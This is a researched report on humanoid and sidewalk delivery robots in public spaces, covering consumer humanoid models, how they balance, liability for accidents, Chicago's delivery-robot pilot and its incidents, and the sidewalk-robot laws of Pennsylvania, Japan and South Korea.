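# Humanoid Robots in Public Streets: Safety, Liability and Social Acceptance

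## What a consumer humanoid robot is, and who is on the street with it

A humanoid robot is a machine with two legs, two arms and a roughly human shape that walks by constantly correcting its balance. Some makers lease them to factories or police forces. A consumer humanoid is one that a private person can buy or rent, and the smallest now cost less than a used car. A delivery robot, by contrast, is a small wheeled machine that carries food or parcels along the sidewalk at about walking speed.

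Owners have begun to take their humanoids out in public. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a column from a society of robotics engineers, describes an owner who reportedly bought a passenger seat for a humanoid named Stewie on a Southwest Airlines flight from Las Vegas to Dallas in May 2026. Within days the airline barred human-like robots from the cabin and from checked baggage, citing the danger of lithium-ion batteries. An airline can set its own rules for robots, but their use on public streets depends on laws that legislators mostly wrote before anyone could buy a walking robot.

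### What is on sale, and how many

Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, China, began shipping its R1 in late 2025. The R1 is 1.23 meters tall, about the height of a seven-year-old child, and weighs somewhat more than one. Unitree also makes the G1, which is slightly taller and heavier. The robotics company 1X sells NEO, which is nearly the height of an adult, for housework. NEO has a padded body, covered joints and a walking speed of 1.4 meters per second (1X, *NEO*). 1X took pre-orders for first deliveries in 2026. Customers can also rent a NEO with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

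| Robot | Height | Mass | Price | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | 1.23 m | about 27 kg | $4,900 | about 1 hour |
| Unitree R1 | 1.23 m | about 29 kg | $5,900 | about 1 hour |
| Unitree G1 | 1.32 m | about 35 kg | $13,500 | about 2 hours |
| 1X NEO | 1.68 m | 30 kg | $20,000, or $499 a month | 4 hours |

The Unitree prices are list prices from early 2026, before tax and shipping. Unitree's price for the G1 dates from February. Versions that let the owner program the robot cost much more. MIT recorded a $60,000 quote for the developer version of the G1, with a purchase date of December 2025.

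UBTECH, another Chinese maker, is close behind. In June it launched the U1, a full-size series priced from 119,800 yuan, and announced 13,361 orders that day (UBTECH, 2026). The series includes a model that is only a partial torso, so not all of those orders are for machines that can walk down a street. Two well-known American humanoids were further from the consumer market. An American product liability lawyer, writing on the legal site Mondaq, described Figure AI's Figure 03 as being tested in homes and Tesla's Optimus as a program for learning and data collection.

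Researchers often define "humanoid" more strictly than shops do. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu et al., 2026) requires hands that can manipulate objects as well as legs, arms and a head, and classes a walking robot without such hands as a "locomotion biped". Unitree's standard R1 falls into that category, since dexterous hands are only an option on the developer version. A robot without working hands can run few errands in a city, so its owner takes it out mainly for people to look at.

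Nearly all humanoids come from China. An industry body's report, summarized in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), put the country's share of world shipments in the first half of the year at 97 percent, which leaves little more than a thousand machines for all other countries. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) quoted a Chinese industry ministry official in October, who said production had passed 40,000 units, across more than 400 models, by the end of June and expected the year's total to pass 100,000. The ministry had made the same forecast in July (Xinhua, *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year*, 2026). Meeting it would take some 60,000 robots in the second half of the year.

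These numbers come from officials and trade bodies with an industry to promote, and they don't show who bought the robots or why. The same industry report described routine deployment at scale. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate from Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, who told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, with a few thousand of them working and most of the rest bought for entertainment. This is one executive's guess, but it matters for safety because entertainment puts robots in front of crowds.

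New trade rules have so far left the small models on the market. In July 2026 the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made mobile robots, except those the Department of War approves. Models that already had authorization may stay on sale, and Unitree told investors that its main products have it (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). China will require export licenses for certain legged robots from December 29, which Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) presented as a matter of national security. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), the weight threshold is 80 kilograms with the battery. That is far above anything in the table, although limits on speed and jumping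 also apply.

### How a two-legged robot stays up

A delivery robot that loses power stays standing on its wheels, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. Its weight sits high above two small feet, so it balances only while its center of mass (the point at which its weight acts) remains above the ground its feet cover, or while its next step lands in time to catch it.

The robot catches itself by repeating a cycle of measurement and correction, typically hundreds of times a second. Sensors in the joints measure the angle of each limb, and a motion sensor like the one in a phone measures how far and how fast the body is tilting. Software compares these readings with the target posture, calculates how hard each motor should push, and sends the commands. The robot can correct a small error by pushing with its ankles. For a larger error it swings its hips or arms, and if that isn't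 enough, it has to step.

A robot has to correct a lean quickly because the further it leans, the faster it tips. In the simplest model, a single mass on top of a light stick, a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the mass and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. For a robot the size of the G1, with its center of mass perhaps 0.7 meters up, √(h/g) is 0.27 seconds, so an uncorrected lean doubles in a little under a fifth of a second. An adult, whose center of mass is about a meter up, has slightly longer.

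A person with a handheld controller could not react fast enough to keep a humanoid robot upright, so software does the balancing whoever is steering. The software can balance very well. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) quotes an industry insider who credited balance algorithms for a new Unitree robot's steady landing after a two-meter jump. However, the company's own video of the jump is weak evidence of how the robot would handle curbs, dogs and wet leaves. To prevent a fall, the software may also make the robot suddenly sidestep or fling out an arm, which a person standing close could not anticipate. Because the motors hold the robot up, cutting the power makes it fall. This complicates the design of an emergency stop, a control that brings a machine to a safe state at once.

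### Who or what is steering

Above the balancing software, something has to choose where the robot goes and what it does.

Remote control means that a person steers the robot in real time. With a small humanoid, the person usually chooses a direction using the sticks and buttons on a handheld controller, and the software works out where each foot lands. The person does not have to be nearby. NEO's owner can pilot it from anywhere through a phone app and a virtual reality headset, and 1X offers sessions in which a staff member supervises the robot from a distance.

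A pre-programmed routine is a fixed sequence of movements, such as a dance or a martial arts display, that the robot plays back once someone starts it. The robot keeps correcting its balance during the routine, but the sequence does not change when a child walks up unless the maker has added a check for that.

An autonomous robot's own software chooses its movements using sensor data. Consumer humanoids are only partly autonomous. The lawyer on Mondaq put NEO at roughly 60 to 70 percent autonomy, with a person in a headset doing the rest. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics rents out cleaning humanoids for $30 an hour, with remote operators supervising them, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids are good at walking and backflips but "very poor at motor skills", and attributed this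 to a shortage of training data.

Most humanoids that people meet in the street are probably remote-controlled, with some preset routines for the audience. This is inferred from the equipment sold with the machines, not from a count. Unitree supplies a handheld controller with every R1 but lets owners program only the developer version, so the owner of an ordinary R1 is limited to the controller and the built-in movements. Passers-by can seldom tell whether a person is controlling a robot. When Figure streamed video of its humanoids sorting packages in May 2026, IEEE RAS noted that many viewers suspected hidden human pilots. After an accident, whether someone was controlling the robot determines whether there is a person whose carelessness a court can examine.

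### The people involved

In a hypothetical accident, a humanoid robot is walking along a sidewalk beside a bicycle lane while a friend of its owner holds the controller. The robot trips on a curb, lurches into the lane and knocks over a cyclist, who breaks her wrist.

The maker built the robot, wrote its software and sends it updates. The seller may be the maker, an importer or a shop. The owner may be a person or a company. The operator is whoever puts the robot to use in that place, such as an events company that has hired it for the afternoon. The friend is the person at the controls. The cyclist is a bystander, someone near the robot who did not choose to deal with it. The city looks after the street, makes some of the rules for it and may send the police.

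One person often fills several of these roles. A hobbyist out for a walk with an R1, for example, is its owner, operator and pilot. When a shop hires a robot for its opening day, a rental firm, the shop and a technician can all be involved, and each has a reason to blame the others if something goes wrong.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The cyclist would have to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused her fall. For instance, the friend may have walked the robot too close to the lane or been looking at a phone. She might also blame the owner for handing the controller to a beginner. If the friend was working for an events company, the company would generally be liable for the mistake. If everyone took reasonable care and the robot tripped anyway, her negligence claim would fail.

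Product liability makes a maker or seller responsible for harm caused by a defective product, and in many legal systems the victim does not have to prove fault. The lawyer on Mondaq lists the three kinds of defect that American courts recognize. A knee motor that seized because of bad assembly would be a manufacturing defect. Balance software that throws any robot of that model sideways at a curb would be a design defect. The third kind is failure to warn. Unitree has a partial answer to that claim, since its product page warns of the R1's "immense power output" and tells users to keep a safe distance at all times, but the cyclist never read the page.

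Strict owner liability makes an owner or keeper responsible for harm even without fault, and many countries apply it to cars or some animals. Under such a rule, the cyclist would only need to show that the robot knocked her down and whose robot it was. The owner would have to pay even if the friend had done nothing wrong. In many places, the rule would not cover a humanoid unless legislators extended it, because a humanoid is neither a car nor an animal. France is an exception because its civil code makes whoever has custody of a thing liable for the harm it causes.

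The lawyer on Mondaq argues that a robot that learns after sale could strain these categories, because a court would struggle to say what its "design" was on the day of the accident. This is less of a problem for the R1, which receives its maker's software updates over the air, so the cyclist's lawyers could request the version history. The Mondaq lawyer's more pressing point is that insurers and their customers have mostly not settled whether existing policies cover injuries caused by robots. A court could order the owner of a $4,900 machine to pay for a broken wrist, and the owner might have no insurance to cover it.

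Apart from any compensation, the authorities can fine or prosecute the people responsible, or take the machine away, as police in Cologne did with a humanoid in October 2026. Consumer humanoids have been on the streets too briefly to have much of a record, so the longer history of delivery robots is useful alongside the first humanoid incidents. Both bear on how people get hurt, who is held responsible, and whether the public will tolerate the machines.

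## Delivery robots on Chicago's sidewalks, 2024 to 2026

Chicago is the best-documented case of robots working among pedestrians. Two companies run delivery robots there under city permits that require them to report injuries, and the city knows roughly how many miles the robots have traveled. Residents who oppose the robots have collected their own reports, which list far more problems than the companies' reports do.

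### How the pilot works

The City Council approved the trial in September 2022. *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (City of Chicago, 2022), from the mayor's office, describes a courier service in which small robots use sidewalks and crosswalks to carry food from restaurants and grocery stores to nearby customers. An earlier press release (City of Chicago, 2022) had proposed a small two-year trial. In that release, the transportation commissioner, Gia Biagi, said the city wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other people on the sidewalk. The city put the operating rules into the terms of a permit for emerging businesses, which its staff could write without going back to the council. The transportation and business licensing departments run the program together.

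Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, started operating in December 2024 in the West Loop and Fulton Market, just west of downtown. Serve Robotics, also from Los Angeles, followed in September 2025 with a service area of 14 neighborhoods on the North and West Sides. In February 2026 each company had 50 robots in the city, according to WBEZ's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026).

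A Coco robot is a box on four wheels with a small flag on a pole, and it can hold eight extra-large pizzas. The restaurant loads the box, locks it with a code and sends it off, and the customer types in another code to open it, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reports that a person watches every Coco robot remotely, while robots from another company, Serve, largely drive themselves and staff step in when necessary.

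The licensing department told CBS News (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*) that permits require the companies to report injuries involving their robots. City staff review monthly reports from each company. Both companies said their robots cannot exceed 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. Coco calls that a pedestrian pace, but it is a slow jog for most people. The program ends after May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

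### The companies' count

Coco and Serve robots covered nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in Chicago in 2025, and the companies reported only "a handful" of safety incidents to the city, according to *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, Government Technology's reprint of a March 2026 Chicago Tribune story. An anonymous blog post that summarizes an earlier Tribune article, *Autonomous Food Delivery Robots Spark Debate In Chicago Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), adds that the robots had delivered nearly 28,000 orders, or about one per mile.

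A 33-year-old man told the Tribune that he tripped over a Serve robot in Lincoln Park, on the North Side, while trying to catch a bus in the fall of 2025. He needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said that the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but also that the company later processed a claim for him. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner near his apartment, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag. He also needed stitches. The two accounts may describe the same accident.

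The speed cap does little to prevent injuries like these, because when a person falls over a robot, the energy of the fall comes from the person. The flag that cut Jonas's eyelid is meant to make the robot easier to see.

The Tribune's story reports "a handful" of incidents without giving an exact number, so any rate depends on an assumed count. Five incidents in 30,000 miles would be one per 6,000 miles, but a count that small could easily have been higher or lower by chance. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution. A true average of 1.6 incidents per 30,000 miles would then produce five or more only 2.5 percent of the time, and a true average of 11.7 would produce five or fewer equally rarely. These two averages give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly one incident per 2,600 miles to one per 18,500.

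| Incidents assumed in 30,000 miles | Average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | one per 10,000 miles | one per 3,400 to one per 48,500 |
| 5 | one per 6,000 miles | one per 2,600 to one per 18,500 |
| 8 | one per 3,750 miles | one per 1,900 to one per 8,700 |

The calculation depends on the quality of the reports. City records for 2025 include a Coco robot that someone had to recover from a canal in July and three Serve robots that people flipped over in December, so several of the handful of incidents may have harmed only the robot. One group may also have flipped all three Serve robots on one evening, which would break the assumption that incidents are independent. The figure is best read as a rate of events that a company thought worth reporting. Even that rate cannot be calculated for consumer humanoids, because no permit requires hobbyists to log how far an R1 has walked.

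### The opponents' count

Josh Robertson, a father in Lincoln Park, liked the robots until he and his family had to step out of the way of one. In the summer of 2025 he started a petition asking the city to pause the program until it published its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. The petition form has an optional field for describing an incident. By December 8, 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had reported incidents, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). WBEZ put the number of reports at around 850 in mid-February 2026, and the count on the petition's site, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), passed 900 a few days later.

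The December figure of 350 reports falls within the year for which the city has mileage data. Over nearly 30,000 miles, that is about one report every 85 miles, or roughly 70 times the rate based on the companies' count. Most of the difference comes from how the two sides collect reports.

The companies report their own incidents, and they can report only the ones they learn about. A pedestrian who has to step into the gutter to get past a robot has little reason to call Coco. When someone does complain, the company reviews its own video and decides what happened. Serve's response to the man who needed stitches suggests how differently a company and an injured person can describe the same event.

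The petition's field, on the other hand, accepts any entry. According to the site, some people used it to report collisions or other troubling contact, others to report obstruction or access problems, and some to express worries about surveillance, which is a fair concern but not an incident. The site doesn't give the number of each. No one checks the entries, and two people can report the same obstruction.

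The respondents are also self-selected. People reach the form because they want the program paused, and residents who walk past robots every day without trouble have no reason to visit it. Press coverage probably changed the mix of respondents too. Between early December and mid-February, the petition gained about 1,050 signatures and 500 incident reports. If each report came from a new signer, nearly half of the new signers reported an incident, compared with about 15 percent of earlier signers. Winter may have made the robots more troublesome, or the news stories may have attracted people who already had a grievance.

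The companies' count is probably the more accurate of the two for injuries that needed a doctor, because people with medical bills tend to make claims, but it is nearly worthless for blocked sidewalks. In December 2025 the city added a category for the robots to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints, so residents could report problems to a neutral party. People who call 311 are also self-selected, but the city can check their complaints against the companies' monthly reports. In March 2026 Robertson was still asking the city to publish its safety data.

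Alderman Daniel La Spata of the 1st Ward held an online meeting with residents and the two robot companies in February 2026 and collected residents' views on letting the robots expand. Of those who responded, 83.7 percent strongly disagreed with expansion. WBEZ's reports don't give the number of respondents, and residents who answer a ward office's questions about robots are likely to feel more strongly than their neighbors. Alderman Bill Conway, whose West Side ward had hosted Coco's robots for a year, told Axios in December that he had received "only a handful of questions" about them. His ward had lived with the robots longest, so familiarity may have softened opinion there, or the people who objected may not have written to him.

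La Spata acted on his survey anyway. He let Coco keep operating in a limited area east of Wood Street and announced that neither company would expand further in the ward. Because the city council will decide whether the robots stay, the views of residents who respond to surveys matter a good deal, whether or not they are typical.

### Blocked sidewalks

Robertson told CBS News that the most common complaint was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. He said those affected included people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. A person on foot can usually get around a stopped robot by stepping onto the grass or off the curb, but a wheelchair user may have to go back to the last curb ramp, if there is room to turn around. These accounts reached the public mostly through Robertson, who is campaigning against the program, so they are evidence that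 the problem exists but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, Ethan Venzon said that several robots sometimes waited for deliveries outside a Lincoln Park restaurant and took up much of the sidewalk. Ainsley Harris, a mother of two who walks with a stroller, a dog and a young child on a bicycle, told WBEZ that she found the robots cute at first but came to dislike them as their numbers grew on her narrow sidewalks. During the winter, robots got stuck in the snow, and passers-by helped some of them out. Serve promised snow tires, and Coco said its robots already had them.

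A software fault can also put many robots in one place at once. Human couriers block sidewalks too, but they don't all make the same mistake at the same time. In September 2026 a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a sidewalk. Coco told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that a deployment error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station for the day. The company said it cleared them within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards. Anyone in a wheelchair would have had to wait or find another way.

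The companies' main reply is that robots take cars off the road. Serve told Axios that cars handle about 90 percent of short delivery trips, and its chief executive, Ali Kashani, has said every robot trip is "one less trip a car has to make". By Serve's own figure, about one trip in ten would not have involved a car, and central Chicago has bicycle couriers. Some customers may also order more often because a robot is available. Biagi said the pilot should find out two things, one of which is whether the robots replace car trips. Answering that requires an estimate of what would have happened without the robots, as well as a count of their deliveries.

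Coco's robots log obstacles such as toppled scooters and construction work so that other robots can avoid them. Since April 2026, the company has shared this information with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, in all its markets, including Chicago. Gioino (2026) explains in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* that the system estimates how long each obstacle will last, perhaps six hours for a scooter or a week for a building site, and the next robot to pass checks whether it is still there. The app speaks a warning about 10 meters before the user reaches the obstacle. Users can report that an obstacle has gone, which updates Coco's maps.

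This could help people who have the BlindSquare app. Its developer, Ilkka Pirttimaa, said that blind people are sometimes afraid of sidewalks because silent electric scooters move fast or stand in the wrong place. Delivery robots are also quiet and stop in awkward places, and Gioino's article mentions no alert for the robots' own positions. Coco's mapping has helped wheelchair users in the Venice district of Los Angeles. The company identified three places where new curb ramps would connect a whole neighborhood, and the city built them, though a robot could still block one.

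### Two bus shelters in three days

On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove straight into a glass side panel of a bus shelter in West Town, on the Near West Side. Security video shows the panel shattering over the robot and the sidewalk. Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter at North Avenue and Larrabee Street, on the North Side. No one was hurt in either crash. Robertson said the outcome would have been very different if a child or a pet had been on the other side of the glass.

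The companies explained the crashes in *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), an article that the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab republished. Kashani said Serve relies on several layers of sensing, so that when one sensor misses something, the others catch it. In West Town, three sensors failed at the same moment, and the robot's video shows that the glass was hard to see.

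Robots, like people, have trouble detecting clean glass. A camera needs an edge or some contrast to find a surface. A laser sensor measures distance by timing the light that bounces back, but clear glass lets most of the light through or reflects it away at an angle. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, noted that winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect, and that rain can wash it clear again. He guessed that changing light had played a part in the crashes.

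If all three of Serve's sensors depended on light, their failures were not independent, because a clean pane of glass can defeat several optical sensors at once. The protection from multiple sensors multiplies only when they fail for different reasons. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is therefore working on an ultrasonic sensor, since sound doesn't pass through glass the way light does.

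Human supervision, Coco's main safeguard, was part of the cause of its robot's crash into a shelter. Carl Hansen, the company's head of government relations, said that dull weather had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had then chosen to steer the robot through the shelter to avoid one of its posts. He said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction".

Afterward Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to drive through a shelter, however clear the way looks. Neither measure makes glass easier to detect, so glass panels elsewhere remain a hazard.

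In a lawsuit over the Coco crash, a lawyer could ask whether the operator had been careless. No person made the decision in the Serve crash, so a lawsuit there would be about the design of the sensors. Neither question had to be settled, because the city held both companies responsible for the cost and they agreed to pay. The firm that maintains the shelters had replaced the glass by Wednesday morning. Some pedestrians injured in other cities have sued.

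Hansen said that Coco's robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries across all cities without hitting a structure like this before. That claim covers only this type of collision. At Chicago's assumed rate of one reported incident per 6,000 miles, a million miles would still mean about 170 reported incidents of other kinds.

People's reactions followed positions they already held. La Spata said "two in seven days is not great", and the pedestrian group Better Streets Chicago wanted the robots removed. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was serving its purpose by showing what needed improvement. Bayard Elfvin, whose building company's camera had recorded the Serve crash, said the robots didn't really bother him. Serve bought an advertisement on the repaired shelter. In it, the robot apologized for taking "breaking into the market" too literally.

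### Attacks on the robots

People have also damaged the robots. Of the three flipped over in Chicago in December 2025, two were standing still and one, which Serve had named Valerie, was on its way to a customer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reported two such episodes in the center of that city within two weeks. In one, a robot ended up on its side late at night. The article compared the episodes to the destruction of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals wrecked in Philadelphia in 2015. 404 Media reported that activists in Los Angeles have filmed robots that passers-by had knocked over.

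Serve seems to have tried to make its robots likable. Each has a name and headlights that resemble eyes, and the company says people regularly write to ask it to name a robot after someone they love. People have also vandalized the robots, and the few recorded cases are too scattered to show whether affection or vandalism is becoming more common.

Attacks on robots can endanger other people as well as cost the company money. A toppled delivery robot is a heavy obstacle on the sidewalk until someone collects it. A shoved humanoid could fall on someone nearby.

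The robots' cameras may discourage attackers, but they also raise privacy concerns. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and the company uses the video to develop self-driving software. Serve gave footage from one of its robots to the Los Angeles police in 2023. In October 2026, two class actions accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, such as facial measurements that can identify a person (CBS News, *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*).

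### Expansion before the deadline

Delivery robots have continued to spread despite the crashes and the petition. Fast Casual's *Wonder, Serve Robotics partner to expand autonomous delivery on Grubhub* (2026) reports that Serve, which had launched in Chicago with Uber Eats, announced in August 2026 that it would also deliver for the ordering service Grubhub in Chicago and two other places. In February neither company had operated on the South Side. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported that by early December Serve had started there, in Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, an area with more than 48,000 residents.

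Coco's new model, the Coco 2, drives itself without a remote operator and can use streets and bicycle lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 miles per hour, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). In 2022 the city described its pilot program as one for sidewalks and crosswalks, so using the Coco 2 on Chicago's streets and bicycle lanes would probably need new permission. This would leave pedestrians more room but put the robots among cyclists. The pilot program's record comes from robots traveling at well under half the Coco 2's top speed.

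## The laws that let delivery robots use the sidewalk, and whether a humanoid fits them

Chicago controls its delivery robots through its own permits, but Philadelphia has much less control because Pennsylvania reserves nearly all authority over sidewalk robots for the state. Japan and South Korea opened their sidewalks to robots in 2023, on different terms. Lawmakers in Pennsylvania and both countries were thinking mainly of small wheeled machines, and a humanoid carrying its owner's groceries fits none of their laws well.

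### Pennsylvania: the robot as pedestrian

Pennsylvania passed its law on "personal delivery devices" in 2020, largely with Republican votes. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* reported that delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx had promoted such bills, while pedestrian and accessibility advocates and the Teamsters union opposed them.

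According to the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation's *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021), the state's law covers ground devices manufactured to transport cargo or goods. A device must be able to drive itself or take remote commands, and it can weigh up to 550 pounds empty. Washington State's limit at the time was 120 pounds. Pennsylvania's sidewalk speed limit is 12 miles per hour, more than double the cap Coco and Serve described in Chicago.

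Pennsylvania law counts a delivery robot as a pedestrian, so it needs no title or registration. Under section 8516 of the vehicle code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, a robot on the sidewalk must yield to all pedestrians and cyclists "or safely navigate around" them. PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, its summary for applicants, mentions only the duty to yield. The difference matters to someone in a wheelchair on a narrow sidewalk, because a robot that may go around them does not have to stop. Read literally, the clause also requires two robots that meet to yield to or go around each other, since both count as pedestrians.

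In Pennsylvania, no one may operate a delivery robot without a state authorization, which lasts a year. For an initial period, normally 90 to 180 days, an employee of the authorized company must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. The department can waive this period for a company with a safe record elsewhere. After the initial period, an employee may monitor the robot remotely, provided they can take over. Every employee who operates or monitors a robot needs an American driver's license. The definitions appear in FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8511. Definitions*.

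Counsel Stack's *§ 8519 — Insurance and liability* (2026) requires liability insurance of at least $100,000 per incident. Justia's *Section 8513* (2025) lets the department require companies to notify both the state and the local police within 24 hours of any accident that injures someone or damages property. A company renewing its authorization must also list its accidents and the number of trips each robot made in the past year. The state could use these figures to calculate accidents per trip, although the companies would supply the data themselves.

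### How little a Pennsylvania city can do

A Pennsylvania city gets 30 days' notice before delivery robots arrive. Under *75 Pa. C.S. § 8517*, it can ban them from a street or sidewalk it controls only after consulting the company and determining that they would be a hazard there. It can also allow them on some faster roads, but it may not otherwise regulate how they operate.

Philadelphia politicians have been looking for a way around this since Avride's robots began carrying Uber Eats orders through the city center in March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* (2026) reported two attempts in May. State Representative Ben Waxman asked the city council to use the hazard clause in the most congested areas, where the robots share sidewalks with café seating, strollers and wheelchairs. Councilmember Jeffery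 Young proposed a $1,000 surcharge on every robot delivery. A fee that size would amount to a ban, and the newspaper noted that it could lead to a lawsuit.

Councilmember Jim Harrity proposed a tax instead. His October bill would charge companies that use machines in place of workers, to replace lost wage tax revenue, according to WHYY's *Philly council member proposes tax on driverless vehicles, delivery robots* (2026). A tax that doesn't restrict the robots' routes or speeds would be harder to challenge as regulation, but companies could still argue that it was meant to drive them out. A bill introduced in the Kentucky General Assembly in February 2026 would rule out this approach there by barring local taxes and fees on delivery robots.

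Waxman's route is legally safer, but it needs evidence that a company can't easily challenge. Cuffe (2026), in *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder*, put Avride's Philadelphia fleet at roughly a dozen robots, and the company has said that each makes about ten trips a day. At around 120 trips a day, serious accidents may be too rare to prove much for years. The city would have to rely on evidence of crowding and near misses, which, as in Chicago, comes mostly from people who already object to the robots. Avride announced in October that it would start carrying orders for Grubhub and the food hall chain Wonder.

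### Japan: notify the police first

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022 to create a category that translates as "remotely operated small vehicle", which took effect on April 1, 2023. Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和５年４月１日から人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023), a leaflet for residents, describes robots that carry people or goods. They can be up to 120 centimeters long, 70 wide and 120 tall, with a top speed of 6 kilometers per hour, a brisk walking pace. Lawmakers took these limits from those for electric wheelchairs.

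The robots use the same sidewalks and crossings as pedestrians and must give way to them. According to *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, the economy ministry's (METI's) summary of the amendment, they must also have an emergency stop button that a person can easily reach from the front or the back, in a color that stands out from the surface around it. This lets a bystander stop the robot without finding its operator.

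Anyone who plans to run such a robot remotely must notify the prefectural public safety commission, which oversees the police, at least a week ahead. Osaka Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の届出要領について* allows private individuals as well as companies to file. The person filing attaches a map of the area and either proof that the robot passed a safety review or other documents on its construction and performance, but the list of attachments does not include proof of insurance.

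Kagoshima Prefectural Police's circular to officers, *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023), explains why Japan chose notification. Trials had shown that small, slow robots could safely follow pedestrian rules, so a general ban was unnecessary, but the police need to know where to find the remote operator. Officers can stop or move a dangerous robot on the spot, and the commission can suspend an operator who breaks the law. The commission can also demand reports and send police staff to inspect the control room, according to Saitama Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作を行う者に対する指示の基準等*. City governments have no part in the notification process.

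### South Korea: certify the machine

South Korea changed two laws in the fall of 2023, one on traffic and one on the robot industry. According to Daum News' *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*, the changes give pedestrian status to outdoor robots that have a safety certificate, and businesses can use them for delivery, patrols and other work. Smart City Korea's *자율주행 실외 로봇 배송* (2019), a government information sheet with later updates, lists limits of 500 kilograms and 15 kilometers per hour. IoT World Today's *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea* adds that the robots must have insurance. The traffic law requires the person running the robot not to endanger or obstruct others on the sidewalk, which is less definite than Japan's rule that the robot gives way.

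The certificate comes from a national scheme, so cities have little power to refuse certified robots. Certification does not give a robot access to every route. Hyundai's wheeled MobED Pro obtained its certificate in June 2026, but Shin (2026) reported in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets* that it was still not allowed on pedestrian crossings. A delivery robot that cannot cross the road is useful mainly on campuses and in housing complexes.

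| | Pennsylvania | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | February 2021 | April 2023 | October and November 2023 |
| Weight limit | 249 kg, empty | none listed | 500 kg |
| Length × width × height | 107 × 81 × 183 cm | 120 × 70 × 120 cm | left to certification |
| Top speed on sidewalks | 19 km/h | 6 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Before the robot goes out | yearly state authorization | notice to the police | safety certificate |
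| Insurance | at least $100,000 per incident | not part of the notice | required |

The basic arrangements have lasted. Pennsylvania's code still included the authorization and insurance rules in 2026. South Korea published a new version of its robot act in October 2025, under a renamed ministry, and its certification scheme was still operating in 2026. Japanese police guidance has since added details, including one that is important for humanoids.

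### Should the robot always give way?

Japan's rule is a strict version of the common default that robots give way to people on the sidewalk. One reason for the default is that waiting delays a delivery robot by a few seconds, while a person who has to move aside may be blind or on crutches, and the robot can't reliably tell. Another is that people settle who goes first through eye contact and small movements, which robots don't read or make well.

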